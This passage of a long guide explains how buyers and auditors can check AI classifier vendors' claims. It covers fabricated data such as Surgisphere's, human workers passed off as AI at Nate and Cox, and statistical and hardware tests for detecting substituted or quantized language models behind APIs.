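Desai's co-authors arranged an outside review with his consent. The reviewers withdrew because Surgisphere, citing confidentiality, would not send them the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". A second paper based on the company's data, in the New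 England Journal of Medicine, was also retracted. In the retraction notice, *Retraction*, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) wrote that some of the paper's authors had never had access to the raw data.

AFEM told doctors to stop using the scoring tool on June 5. Its statement appears in Retraction Watch's *Group withdraws COVID-19 scoring tool based on Surgisphere data* (2020). AFEM wrote that the retractions did not make clear what the database really was, but that they suggested nobody could validate it.

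That description still fits the evidence. The denials from seven hospitals are strong evidence against the Australian data, but Australians made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients, and the retractions don't establish how much of the rest Surgisphere invented, if any. Offord later described the company as defunct in *Physician Behind Surgisphere Scandal Switches Medical Licenses*, so an audit now seems unlikely. AFEM didn't need an audit to make its decision, because doctors had no reason to rely on the 93.6 percent figure even if it was accurate.

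### Records of patients who may never have existed

Synthetic test items, which someone has made up or generated with software, are legitimate if their makers disclose that they are synthetic. The AI-written essays in the school's test were generated for the test, but they are still real examples of AI writing. A generated medical record, however, is not a real example if the claim is about real patients. Suppose a programmer creates 5,000 imaginary patients and marks each as having a stroke if a formula based on age and blood pressure exceeds some limit. A classifier could score nearly 100 percent by learning the formula, and that score wouldn't show how well it works on real patients.

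Researchers have built many models on records that might be invented. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where users share data. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how it was collected. The researchers found 125 studies that had used the datasets to build prediction models. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice.

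Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicate records and very few missing values, whereas real patient data usually have many missing values. Papers that used the stroke dataset gave several incompatible accounts of its origin, including clinics in Bangladesh and the World Health Organization. *Predictive modelling and identification of key risk factors for stroke* traces it to health records managed by the consulting firm McKinsey, but also calls the source confidential. A separate set of photographs, supposedly of 1,024 different stroke patients, included several of Sylvester Stallone.

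*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records from a public repository, and the researchers admit they can't tell whether the measurements came from real patients.

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the site are "entirely legitimate" but that these datasets are not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions. That is reasonable, but users can follow this advice only if the uploader says which data are synthetic. Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works.

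It takes little effort to check item-level data for duplicates, impossible totals and a lack of gaps, and any buyer who receives such data should do so. These signs justify questions but don't prove that the data was invented, because a company may have filled the gaps in real data with estimates. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the data is real either, since a careful forger would leave some gaps.

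### Tracing a random draw

Better evidence comes from following items back to where they started. For that, each one needs a provenance record, which should contain:

- a saved copy of exactly what the classifier received;
- the hash of that copy;
- the date and time of capture;
- the source, such as a web address, a camera or a hospital;
- the name of whoever labelled it, and a note of any later change, such as cropping.

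Keeping copies of the web pages is standard advice for testing phishing detectors. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020) recommends saving the structure of each page and dating every item, since a page can't be analyzed once its address stops working.

A matching hash can't show that an item was ever real, because an invented record has a hash too. So an auditor should pick some items at random and trace each to an original that the vendor doesn't control, such as the patient's file at the hospital. Web archives can help with pages and pictures, but their coverage is incomplete. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that the Wayback Machine, the largest such archive, had records for only 21.3 percent of 1,000 dead image links. An item's absence from an archive is therefore weak evidence that someone invented it.

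The auditor can calculate how many items to draw in the same way as for confirming an error rate. If 5 percent of the items are invented, an auditor who draws 59 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the auditor finds none, the vendor could still have invented a few percent of the items, but that would barely change the score. Suppose a product gets 900 of 1,000 items right, and 50 of those 900 are invented. It then gets 850 of the 950 real items right, or 89.5 percent instead of 90.

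The calculation assumes that tracing an invented item always exposes it. If forged paperwork fools the auditor half the time, the auditor needs 119 draws for the same assurance. The auditor should choose the items, and only after the vendor has handed over the complete list with its hashes. Otherwise the vendor could steer the auditor towards items it knows are sound.

Invented items may also be clustered. A random draw of 59 patients from Surgisphere's 96,032 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one of the 63 Australians. When items come from many institutions, drawing institutions first and asking each whether it took part works better. If a fifth of them never did, 14 draws have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that didn't. The auditor can also investigate whatever looks odd, as the Guardian did, but should report those checks separately.

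An item that nobody can trace may still be real, because a hospital may have closed or a photographer may not reply. If 3 of 59 sampled items remain untraced, the Wilson interval for the untraceable share of the whole set runs from about 2 to 14 percent. The tester can treat that share like dead links and calculate the score twice, once as if the product got all those items right and once as if it got them all wrong.

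### Objections from privacy and trade secrets

Surgisphere's stated reason for refusing to transfer data to the reviewers' computers had some merit. Hospital records are confidential, and a vendor shouldn't send them to every customer who doubts its claims. But there are ways to check records without moving them.

An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the sampled records on the vendor's or the hospital's premises and take nothing away. The auditor can also phone the hospitals and report only that, for example, 14 out of 14 confirmed their part. The signatories of the open letter asked for totals from each hospital instead of individual records, and the hospitals could have compared those totals with their own. Very small totals might identify a patient, but the vendor can merge them.

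Some contracts forbid a vendor to name its clients. Lumley responds in StatsChat that an audit is "not worth much" unless it verifies that a sample of hospitals chosen by the auditor took part. The vendor can ask its clients for permission, and if none of several hundred will confirm anything, even in confidence, a buyer should disregard the score. Robert Kiley of Wellcome, a research funder, told Wise in *Data transparency* that papers based on private data should still state how others can apply for access, typically through a committee. A vendor's test report could also include this information.

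The usual trade-secret objection is that test items are expensive to make and lose their value once outsiders have seen them. This is a good reason not to publish the whole set, but a much weaker reason not to show an auditor 59 items, since the vendor can replace those afterwards.

Tracing 59 medical records might still take an auditor weeks, which would be excessive for a cheap spam filter but a small expense for a tool that decides who gets a ventilator. The Lancet adopted a lighter requirement after the retraction. Under the new rule, quoted in *The Lancet changes editorial policy* (2020), more than one author must have directly accessed and verified the data, and in a partnership between academics and a company, at least one of those authors must be an academic. A buyer who can't afford an audit can at least ask the vendor to name two people who have seen the original records, one of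 whom doesn't work for the vendor.

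## Establishing that a model ran at all

A tester can prove that every test item is real and correctly labelled and still not know what classified it. The vendor's AI may not exist or may not work well enough to use, in which case the verdicts come from something else.

| Source of the verdicts | How well it scores | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that examines the input, such as a default verdict or a random answer | No better than chance | Respond to a change in the content |
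| People | Often very well | Judge thousands of new items in a minute |
| A lookup list | Well on listed items | Classify unlisted ones |
| A file of old results | As well as the file | Classify items chosen on the day |

A product can combine several of these substitutes, as BAIR may have done with its list of sites and its failing server. Measuring accuracy alone won't reveal that people have replaced the model, because they may be better at the task than any model. Putting harmless content at a listed address, as in the test for leakage, can reveal a lookup list, but it won't reveal a person who looks at the page.

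### Cox Media Group's Active Listening

In 2023 Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. The company said that AI detected "pertinent conversations" through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers. A roofer could supposedly buy a territory with a 10- or 20-mile radius and get a weekly list of people who had talked about needing a roof. Such software would be a classifier, since it would have to sort conversations into relevant and irrelevant ones.

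According to the FTC's complaint of August 2026, the service used no voice data. It consisted of email lists that Cox bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The people on the lists lived all over the country, and only a fraction were near the business that had paid for the list.

Cox coached its employees to tell skeptical customers that an "AI algorithm" added people to a list when a microphone picked up certain words. Employees named Alexa, Google and Samsung among 570 data sources. As proof, they pointed out that almost every app asks for microphone access. But an app can have that access without sending anyone a recording. A customer could have asked to see one conversation, with the speaker's consent, and the score the AI had given it.

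Checking where the people on the list lived would have been even easier. Distant addresses would have disproved the promise of local customers but not the claim about AI, because the vendor could have used a real voice classifier with poor location data.

Cox got the service from a smaller firm, MindSift, and sold it under its own name. The FTC also charged MindSift and a third company, 1010 Digital Works, with supplying Cox with misleading sales materials and answers to customers' questions. The complaint against Cox doesn't state whether Cox knew the claims were false. Anyone buying from a reseller should therefore find out which company runs the model and question that company directly, because the reseller's sales staff may never have seen it work.

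The companies agreed to pay $930,000, including $880,000 from Cox, and the FTC made the orders final on August 26, 2026. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight over fake AI listening ads* (2026) reports that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For the next 20 years, they may not misrepresent their marketing services and must keep any test or study that contradicts their claims.

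A vendor can also own a classifier and invent its results. Kubient, an advertising company, sold software for detecting ad views by bots. It told investors that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 percent more fraud than competing products. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Kubient had analysed "no actual data", as the law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts in *The First Real Test* (2026). Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case over accounting fraud and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

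### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate was a shopping app, not a classifier, but the court case against its founder, Albert Saniger, describes in unusual detail how a company might pass off people's work as a machine's. A shopper who found sneakers on a website could tap "buy" in the app, which would choose the size, fill in the payment and delivery details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that AI did all this "without human intervention". He raised over $42 million, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025).

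Prosecutors allege that Nate completed "effectively zero percent" of orders automatically. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed purchases by hand. Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology could never consistently complete purchases.

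Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret. He restricted access to the dashboard that showed it, partly on the grounds that the data was a "trade secret". A company can have good reasons to hide how its model works, but the share of orders that people handle reveals almost nothing about the model's design.

According to the SEC's complaint, an employee of one investor asked Saniger in early 2020 how often the automation currently failed and a person had to step in. Saniger replied that it succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, "assuming we had a user base that fairly represents the entire world", and more than 99 percent of the time for the app's target audiences and main sites. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time.

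Even without knowing that, the investor could have noticed that the first figure described imaginary users instead of Nate's orders that day. It would have been harder for Nate to evade being asked how many orders the app had received the previous week and in how many of them a person had typed anything.

In June 2021, an employee told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That fall, Nate started using bots, simpler programs that could complete purchases only on websites they had been trained on. The SEC says the bots handled a significant portion of orders. From then on, an investor who tested only for hidden workers could have found real automation and still been wrong about its type.

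The technology news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, and the company closed in January 2023. After the article, Saniger allegedly maintained that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases". In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with one count each of securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a separate civil suit.

Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 11, 2026, he was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for November 5, according to Quinn Emanuel. He is presumed innocent, and the two government accounts of his conduct are allegations.

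### A demonstration on the auditor's own items

The checks below are ordered from weakest to strongest. The first is a live demonstration, in which the auditor brings items the vendor has never seen and watches the product classify them. Because the items are new, the product can't be replaying saved results, and most lookup lists would fail. A video is no substitute because it can be staged. The SEC alleged that the truck maker Nikola had promoted a prototype with a video in which it seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill.

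A live demonstration doesn't rule out the possibility that people are doing the model's work. According to the SEC's complaint, Saniger required engineers to stand by during demonstrations so that test purchases would succeed. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors placed later. Workers could therefore have completed an order even when an investor tried the app alone at home.

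The auditor can make this harder by testing without notice, through an account that the vendor can't link to the auditor. The final orders against Cox let FTC staff pose as customers for the same reason. Testing at night is less useful than it seems, because 3 a.m. in New York is mid-afternoon in the Philippines.

A product may also fail a demonstration because the network is slow, the settings are wrong or the files are in an unfamiliar format. The vendor should have a chance to fix such problems, but the auditor should then repeat the demonstration with fresh items.

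### Changed inputs and duplicates

The auditor can check whether the answers depend on the content of the input by changing the part that should decide them. For a classifier that looks for knives in X-ray images, the auditor could scan 20 bags twice, once with a knife and once with a harmless metal object of similar size. A program whose answers don't depend on the images will get both scans right for at most a quarter of the bags on average, no matter how often it answers "knife". It would get both right for 12 or more of the 20 bags less than once in a thousand tests.

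People would pass this test easily. A program that reacted only to the amount of metal might also pass if the second scan contained no metal, which is why the harmless object matters. A real but mediocre classifier could fail, because if it misses half of all knives, it can't get more than about half the pairs right. If a classifier gets 7 of 20 pairs right, the auditor needs more pairs to distinguish it from a program that ignores the images.

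The same method could have tested Active Listening. Suppose 200 volunteers live near a roofing company and use the devices that Cox named. The auditor picks 100 at random to spend two weeks talking about needing a new roof, while the others avoid the subject. If the service detects even a fifth of the talkers, about 20 of them should appear on the roofer's list, along with few of the others. If the list comes from a data broker, the two groups should appear about equally often. The volunteers would first have to check that their microphones were on, because even a service that works could miss many talkers who had switched them off.

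Sending the same item twice helps detect hidden workers. Many models return the same score each time, but two people may disagree about a borderline case. Suppose reviewers disagree about one such case in ten. If the auditor submits 40 borderline items twice, on different days and under different filenames, the chance that human reviewers would give matching verdicts on all 40 pairs is 1.5 percent.

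A vendor can pass a repeat-submission test by storing each answer and returning it when the same file arrives again. Changing a single pixel defeats a simple store, although it may also shift a real model's score slightly. Results can differ for legitimate reasons, because some models have randomness built in and the vendor may have updated the product between submissions. Matching verdicts don't prove that a model ran, since a default verdict or a lookup list would give the same answer each time too.

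### Response times and bursts

People can imitate a classifier's answers more easily than its speed. The number of people needed to handle a burst of items is:

people needed = items × seconds per item / seconds allowed

Suppose a vendor has 300 reviewers who each take 30 seconds to judge an image, so together they can judge 600 images a minute. If the auditor sends 10,000 new images at once, the reviewers would need nearly 17 minutes to judge them all. Returning every verdict within a minute would require 5,000 people working at the same time.

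| Images answered within a minute | People needed at 30 seconds each | People needed at 3 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

The result depends heavily on how fast people work, so the auditor should first time a few people on similar items. A burst of 100 images would prove little about a company with hundreds of contractors.

When a task is slow for people, timing one item can be enough. Most people take about four minutes to read a 1,000-word essay, so a verdict returned in two seconds didn't come from someone who had read it. Saniger told one investor that Nate processed an average order in 10 seconds, while the SEC says manual orders took substantially longer. An investor could have tested that claim by timing an order, even if workers were standing by to process it.

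A vendor could have people handle ordinary traffic and answer a burst with a simple program or at random, so the auditor should build the burst from items with known answers. If a product is right about 97 percent of images at a normal pace but only 70 percent in a burst, something different may have handled the burst. An overloaded server that returned default verdicts could produce the same drop, so the auditor should also check which images the product got wrong. If nearly all the errors are missed knives, the default is probably "no knife".

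Slow answers don't prove that people are involved. Many services limit how many items a customer may send per minute, and some process large batches overnight. The auditor should agree with the vendor on the size of the burst, but not its date.

### Logs and bills

Servers usually keep logs, files that record each request. The auditor can note the exact time and hash of every submission, then ask for the log entries for 50 submissions chosen at random. Each entry should give the arrival time, the input's hash, when the model started and finished, and the score it produced. The score must agree with the verdict the auditor received, because a vendor could run a model and ignore its answer.

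The auditor should also ask for records of any queue in which people handle items. Nate's dashboard contained the most important figure, and if the allegations are true, the investor could have answered their question just by looking at it.

A vendor can write a false log after the test. To make this harder, the auditor can require a hash of the whole log every hour, before revealing which entries the vendor must hand over. A program could still generate false entries as the requests arrive, so even a perfect log doesn't prove that the model ran.

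Genuine logs often have gaps and discrepancies. Two clocks may differ by a few seconds, a failed request may appear twice, and a vendor may delete inputs quickly to protect its customers' privacy. A constant difference of three seconds is probably a clock error. If entries are missing mainly for the difficult items, people may have handled those items instead of the model.

Bills from a cloud-computing company are harder to forge because the auditor can confirm them with the company, but they may be surprisingly small. Suppose a vendor classifies a million images a month, each taking 0.2 seconds on a rented processor that costs $3 an hour. The computing costs about $167. If people earning $5 an hour spent 30 seconds on each image instead, they would work 8,333 hours and cost about $41,700. An auditor can therefore often learn more from payments to contractors than from the computing bill.

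A computing bill doesn't prove that a model ran, since any demanding program can produce one and the bill may cover other products. A vendor with no bill may own its computers. Large payments to contractors can be innocent too, since many companies hire people to label training data or answer customers' questions. But if contractors' hours rise and fall with the number of items classified over several months, people are probably involved in classifying them.

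### A witnessed run on an isolated machine

The strongest check is to run the software where nobody outside the room can help it:

1. The auditor supplies a newly wiped computer and watches the vendor install the software.
2. The auditor records the software's hash, then disconnects the network cable and removes any wireless hardware.
3. The auditor loads new test items and keeps the labels elsewhere.
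4. The software classifies the items, and the auditor copies the verdicts before anyone reconnects the computer.

This rules out remote workers and any list or model on another computer. A lookup list or results file stored inside the software won't help with new items. NIST's face recognition tests use much the same arrangement.

A vendor that supplies the computer could hide a mobile modem in it. A vendor employee at the keyboard could enter some of the verdicts, so the auditor should operate the machine. Even an honest run proves only that the vendor has a working classifier. Customers may still be getting their verdicts from people or a different model.

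The software may fail in isolation because it needs to contact a license server or download a database. The vendor can usually copy what the software needs onto the computer beforehand. A product built on another company's online model can't run in isolation at all, and the vendor should be willing to say so.

Some vendors will refuse because they fear the auditor will copy the model. They can hold the run on their own premises and keep the disk afterwards. But setting up and supervising the run may take days, which is too much effort for a cheap essay detector. A buyer of such a product can learn most of what it needs from altered pairs and a large burst of new items.

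### Scoring the machine and the people separately

A vendor can reasonably use people if it says so, and a service that sends uncertain cases to trained reviewers may be better than software alone. Customers need to know because the cost of reviewers grows with the number of items, and because strangers may be reading confidential documents. Nate's shoppers could get their sneakers whether software or a person filled in the form, but its investors were paying for technology that could handle more orders without more staff. The SEC says the claims about AI would have guided investors' view of how "scalable" the technology was.

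A test of a mixed service should record the model's score before any reviewer sees the item. Suppose a model is confident about 800 of 1,000 images and gets 776 of them right. The vendor sends the other 200 to reviewers, who get 180 right. According to the recorded scores, the model would have got 120 of those 200 right at its usual threshold.

| What the auditor scores | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
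| Model, on images it decided alone | 776 of 800 | 97% |
| Reviewers, on images they received | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Model, on all images | 896 of 1,000 | 89.6% |
| Combined service | 956 of 1,000 | 95.6% |

A vendor that advertises "97 percent accurate AI" is leaving out the hardest fifth of the images. It can correctly advertise 95.6 percent for the whole service if it doesn't credit that result to the model alone. The report should give the model's accuracy on all images, the combined accuracy of the model and reviewers, and the share of images that people decided, here 20 percent. It should also give sensitivity and false-positive rates for both the model and the combined service, since reviewers may reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

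The combined score holds only while the vendor has enough reviewers. If a customer sends four times as many images, the model will be unsure about 800 of them. If the reviewers can still handle only 200 and the model has to decide the other 600, the combined accuracy falls from 95.6 to 91.1 percent.

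## Establishing that it was the model the vendor named

A witnessed run can prove that a vendor has a working classifier, but customers may still get their verdicts from another one. Suppose a detector classifies 95 percent of essays correctly in a March test. In April the vendor starts sending half of all essays to a cheaper model that gets 85 percent right. Schools now get 90 percent accuracy, but the March report still lists 95 percent because the test covered only the first model.

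In model substitution, the vendor answers requests with a different model from the one it named to the customer. The explanation is often innocent. A detector of AI text has to change when new chatbots appear, and Epic's second sepsis model was much better than its first. Vendors also fix faults and replace old computers. If a product relies on another company's model, its vendor may not know the model has changed.

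A vendor can also save money by quantizing a model, which means storing the numbers inside it less precisely, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 16, so that it needs less memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested quantized versions of Meta's language model Llama 3. Quantization lowered the larger model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam only slightly, from 78.2 to 77.8 percent, but it lowered the smaller model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.4 to 15.2 percent. A buyer therefore needs a new test to tell whether a quantized classifier is as good as the original.

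### Comparing scores with a reference copy

Substitution is easiest to detect when the auditor has a copy of the tested classifier, either because the model is public or because the vendor deposited it with a laboratory. The auditor can then send the same items to the copy and the live service and compare the outputs.

Suppose the vendor sends 10 percent of requests to a substitute whose verdict differs from the named model's on 5 percent of items. The chance of a mismatch on any one request is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. The chance of seeing no mismatch in n requests is 0.995^n, which falls below 5 percent at n = 598. A substitute is much easier to detect by comparing scores than by comparing verdicts, because two models that both answer "human" will seldom give exactly the same score.

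| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Requests needed if 5% of verdicts differ | Requests needed if every score differs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 1 |
| 10% | 598 | 29 |
| 1% | 5,990 | 299 |

These numbers give a 95 percent chance of at least one mismatch, on the assumption that an honest service always matches the copy exactly. But different processors and software round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services offering Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2, with the models' randomness switched off. The outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy.

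The auditor should therefore first run the copy on two or three kinds of machine and ignore differences no larger than those between the machines. Even then, an item very close to the threshold may get different verdicts. If an honest service mismatches once in 1,000 requests, the chance of at least one mismatch in 598 is 45 percent, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of substitution. If the auditor sends 1,600 requests and counts five or more mismatches as evidence of substitution, an honest service would fail about 2 percent of the time, and a service that substituted 10 percent of requests would fail about 96 percent of the time.

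A vendor that recognises the test items can send them to the model it named and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor should use new items that look like ordinary traffic and submit them over several weeks.

A buyer without a copy of the model can save the scores from the original test, resubmit some of the same items later, and compare the results. This costs almost nothing and will reveal most changes the vendor isn't trying to hide, but a dishonest vendor could store the original scores and return them.

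### Language models that work as classifiers

Some classifiers are now general-purpose language models given an instruction such as "Did AI write this essay? Answer yes or no." The company that sells the classifier usually rents the model from its developer or a reseller. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 such models, priced in March 2026 from $0.05 to $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word). A reseller that charges for an expensive model but runs a cheap one can keep most of the difference.

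Comparing outputs one by one doesn't work well here, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The customer may also not be able to see instructions that the provider adds to every request.

Asking the model for its name is unreliable, since a provider can instruct it to give a false one. Earlier researchers trained programs to tell different models apart by their writing style, with about 98 percent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used this method to tell original models from quantized versions, they got only about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

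Researchers have since developed better statistical tests, four of which appear below. They all need a service that returns free text, so a school checking an essay detector that returns only a number would have to compare scores instead. However, the detector's vendor can run the tests on its own supplier, and the school can ask for the results.

**The rank-based uniformity test.** Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, assume that the auditor has a copy of the genuine model. The test works as follows:

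1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and has the copy answer every prompt 100 times.
2. For each token in a response, the auditor looks up its position in the copy's list of likely next tokens. The average logarithm of these positions is the response's score, so surprising responses score high.
3. The auditor works out what share of the copy's 100 responses to the same prompt scored lower than the service's response.
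4. If the service runs the same model, the 100 shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor measures how uneven they are with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. With 100 prompts, identical models produce a value above about 0.46 only 5 percent of the time. If the service's responses were surprising enough to spread the shares evenly from 0.5 to 1, the value would be about 8.3.

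Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all and averaged the detection rates. Across three models, the average was between 39 and 64 percent when the substitute was a 4-bit version of the original. For 8-bit versions it was between 5 and 13 percent, hardly better than the 5 percent false-alarm rate that the test allows. The test also reacts to a changed temperature, which is useful if the customer chose the temperature, but an honest provider with a different default setting could fail.

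**IRIS.** When asked for a random number, language models, like people, tend to give some numbers more often than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses this tendency to identify models from text alone. The auditor collects short random strings, such as eight digits, from a trusted source of the genuine model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell the models' responses apart. The auditor doesn't need a copy of any model.

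To detect whether a vendor sends some requests to a substitute model, the auditor counts "tells", responses that the genuine model would rarely give. To estimate the share of substituted requests, the auditor subtracts the genuine model's tell rate from the service's, then divides by the difference between the substitute's rate and the genuine model's. If the genuine model produces tells 2 percent of the time, the substitute 62 percent and the service 20 percent, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 30 percent.

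Zhang and colleagues simulated services that sent 30 percent of requests to a substitute model. With 80 requests, IRIS caught 85 percent of these services on average, and it raised false alarms 1.7 percent of the time. The 85 percent excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related. A provider could also notice an odd request for random digits and send it to the genuine model.

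In a live check, IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same public model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to quantization and differences in low-level software. A buyer who has forbidden quantization would want to know about it, but such a difference would not justify accusing a provider of running an entirely different model.

In **KBF**, a test by Fang and colleagues, the auditor asks the developer's official service for obscure numbers that few models get right, and keeps the questions that the service answers the same way each time. The answers can be wrong, because a repeated mistake identifies a model just as well as a correct answer. The auditor then asks the official service these questions again, measures how often its answers differ from the recorded ones, and calculates a 99 percent upper limit for that rate. The suspect service fails if its rate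 of disagreement with the recorded answers is significantly above the limit.

For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions, and the official service gave inconsistent answers to about five of them (1.6 percent). The upper limit is about 4.1 percent, and a suspect service would fail with about 20 mismatches.

KBF caught all 155 full substitutions that would have made commercial sense. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine services or in another 28 on a larger group of models, but even if those 44 tests were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.6 percent. Partial substitution was harder to catch. With two rounds of questions, the detection rate reached 95 percent only when a cheap substitute handled at least 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the models. An audit cost at most $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

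Fang and colleagues also audited six models on six resellers' platforms. Not every platform offered every model, so they tested 28 services. Seven failed, including six sold as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers treat these failures as a reason to investigate, because the test cannot determine why the answers differed.

**API-TAIL.** Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed their test to tolerate honest differences in settings. The auditor needs a copy of the model and sends 200 ordinary prompts. The auditor uses the copy to calculate how surprising each response is, compared with what the model would normally produce:

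z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A higher temperature makes all the responses somewhat more surprising, whereas partial substitution makes a few of them very surprising. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the z values average about zero, then counts the responses with z above 3. To set a limit for this count, the auditor runs the copy under 16 to 19 plausible settings and finds the number that honest responses exceed at most 5 percent of the time under each setting. In the experiments, the limit was five to eight responses out of 200.

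When a substitute model handled 10 percent of the requests, API-TAIL's detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 cases. The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model. In one case with long responses, the test almost never caught that release, even when it handled a quarter of the requests.

No honest service with ordinary settings failed more than 6.9 percent of its audits. But when Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the model developer's own service failed 27 percent. A provider that openly added its own instructions to each request failed 79 percent of audits with short responses and 99 percent of those with long ones.

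| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported detection | Likely cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | A copy of the model | 39–64% for 4-bit versions, averaged over all shares of substitution | A different temperature |
| IRIS | Responses from the genuine model and likely substitutes | 85% with 30% substitution, for models it can tell apart | Quantization or different server software |
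| KBF | Access to the official service | 155 of 155 full substitutions | A change to the official service after the auditor recorded its answers |
| API-TAIL | A copy of the model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases with 10% substitution | Settings the auditor did not anticipate |

The tests are hard to rank because each group of researchers found that its own did best. Fang and colleagues ran several rival tests on genuine services with different instructions and temperatures. IRIS raised six false alarms in 30 trials, and an older test that compares whole distributions of responses raised 29. Mei and colleagues adjusted the rank-based test to allow for the same range of settings as API-TAIL does, and it then detected none of the 10 percent substitutions.

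Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If an honest provider is tested every month and each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the provider has a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. A buyer should repeat a failed test with new prompts and ask the provider about its settings before accusing it.

A cooperative vendor can make detecting a substituted model easier. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an auditor add a secret pattern of word choices to the summaries that some models give of their reasoning. The pattern identifies the model that wrote the summary, but a different model could still have produced the answer.

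### Attestation by secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program it is running. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could offer one for a language model, and the same steps would work for an image classifier or an essay detector:

1. A processor starts the program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. For a large model, a graphics processor with similar protection joins it over an encrypted link.
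2. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. The program then hashes the model and checks that the result is the expected one.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
4. The processor puts the software's hashes and the public key in a report, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with those recorded in the accuracy test, and uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

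Without the last step, a vendor could show customers a genuine report from one machine and answer their requests on another.

The vendor can keep the model secret, because the customer needs only its hash. But someone outside the company has to inspect the program that runs the model, because a rigged program could load the right model, check its hash and then ignore the model's output. The code that prepares the input and applies the threshold should also run inside the protected area, since a change to either can alter the verdict.

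Attestation slows a service down by an amount that depends on the equipment and its configuration. On an Nvidia H100 processor, Cai and colleagues measured a 15 percent drop in output when handling one request at a time and a 3 percent drop when handling 64 at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports drops of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. A vendor that loses 20 percent needs about 25 percent more machines to serve the same customers.

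The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that this includes trusting its signing keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly, for example by measuring power use. Song adds that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Cai and colleagues consider attestation the strongest defence against substitution that they examined, but say providers first have to adopt it.

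### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model, and the customer doesn't have to trust any hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the model later without detection.
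2. It rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. For operations that are hard to write this way, it uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. It runs the model on the customer's input and commits to all the intermediate results.
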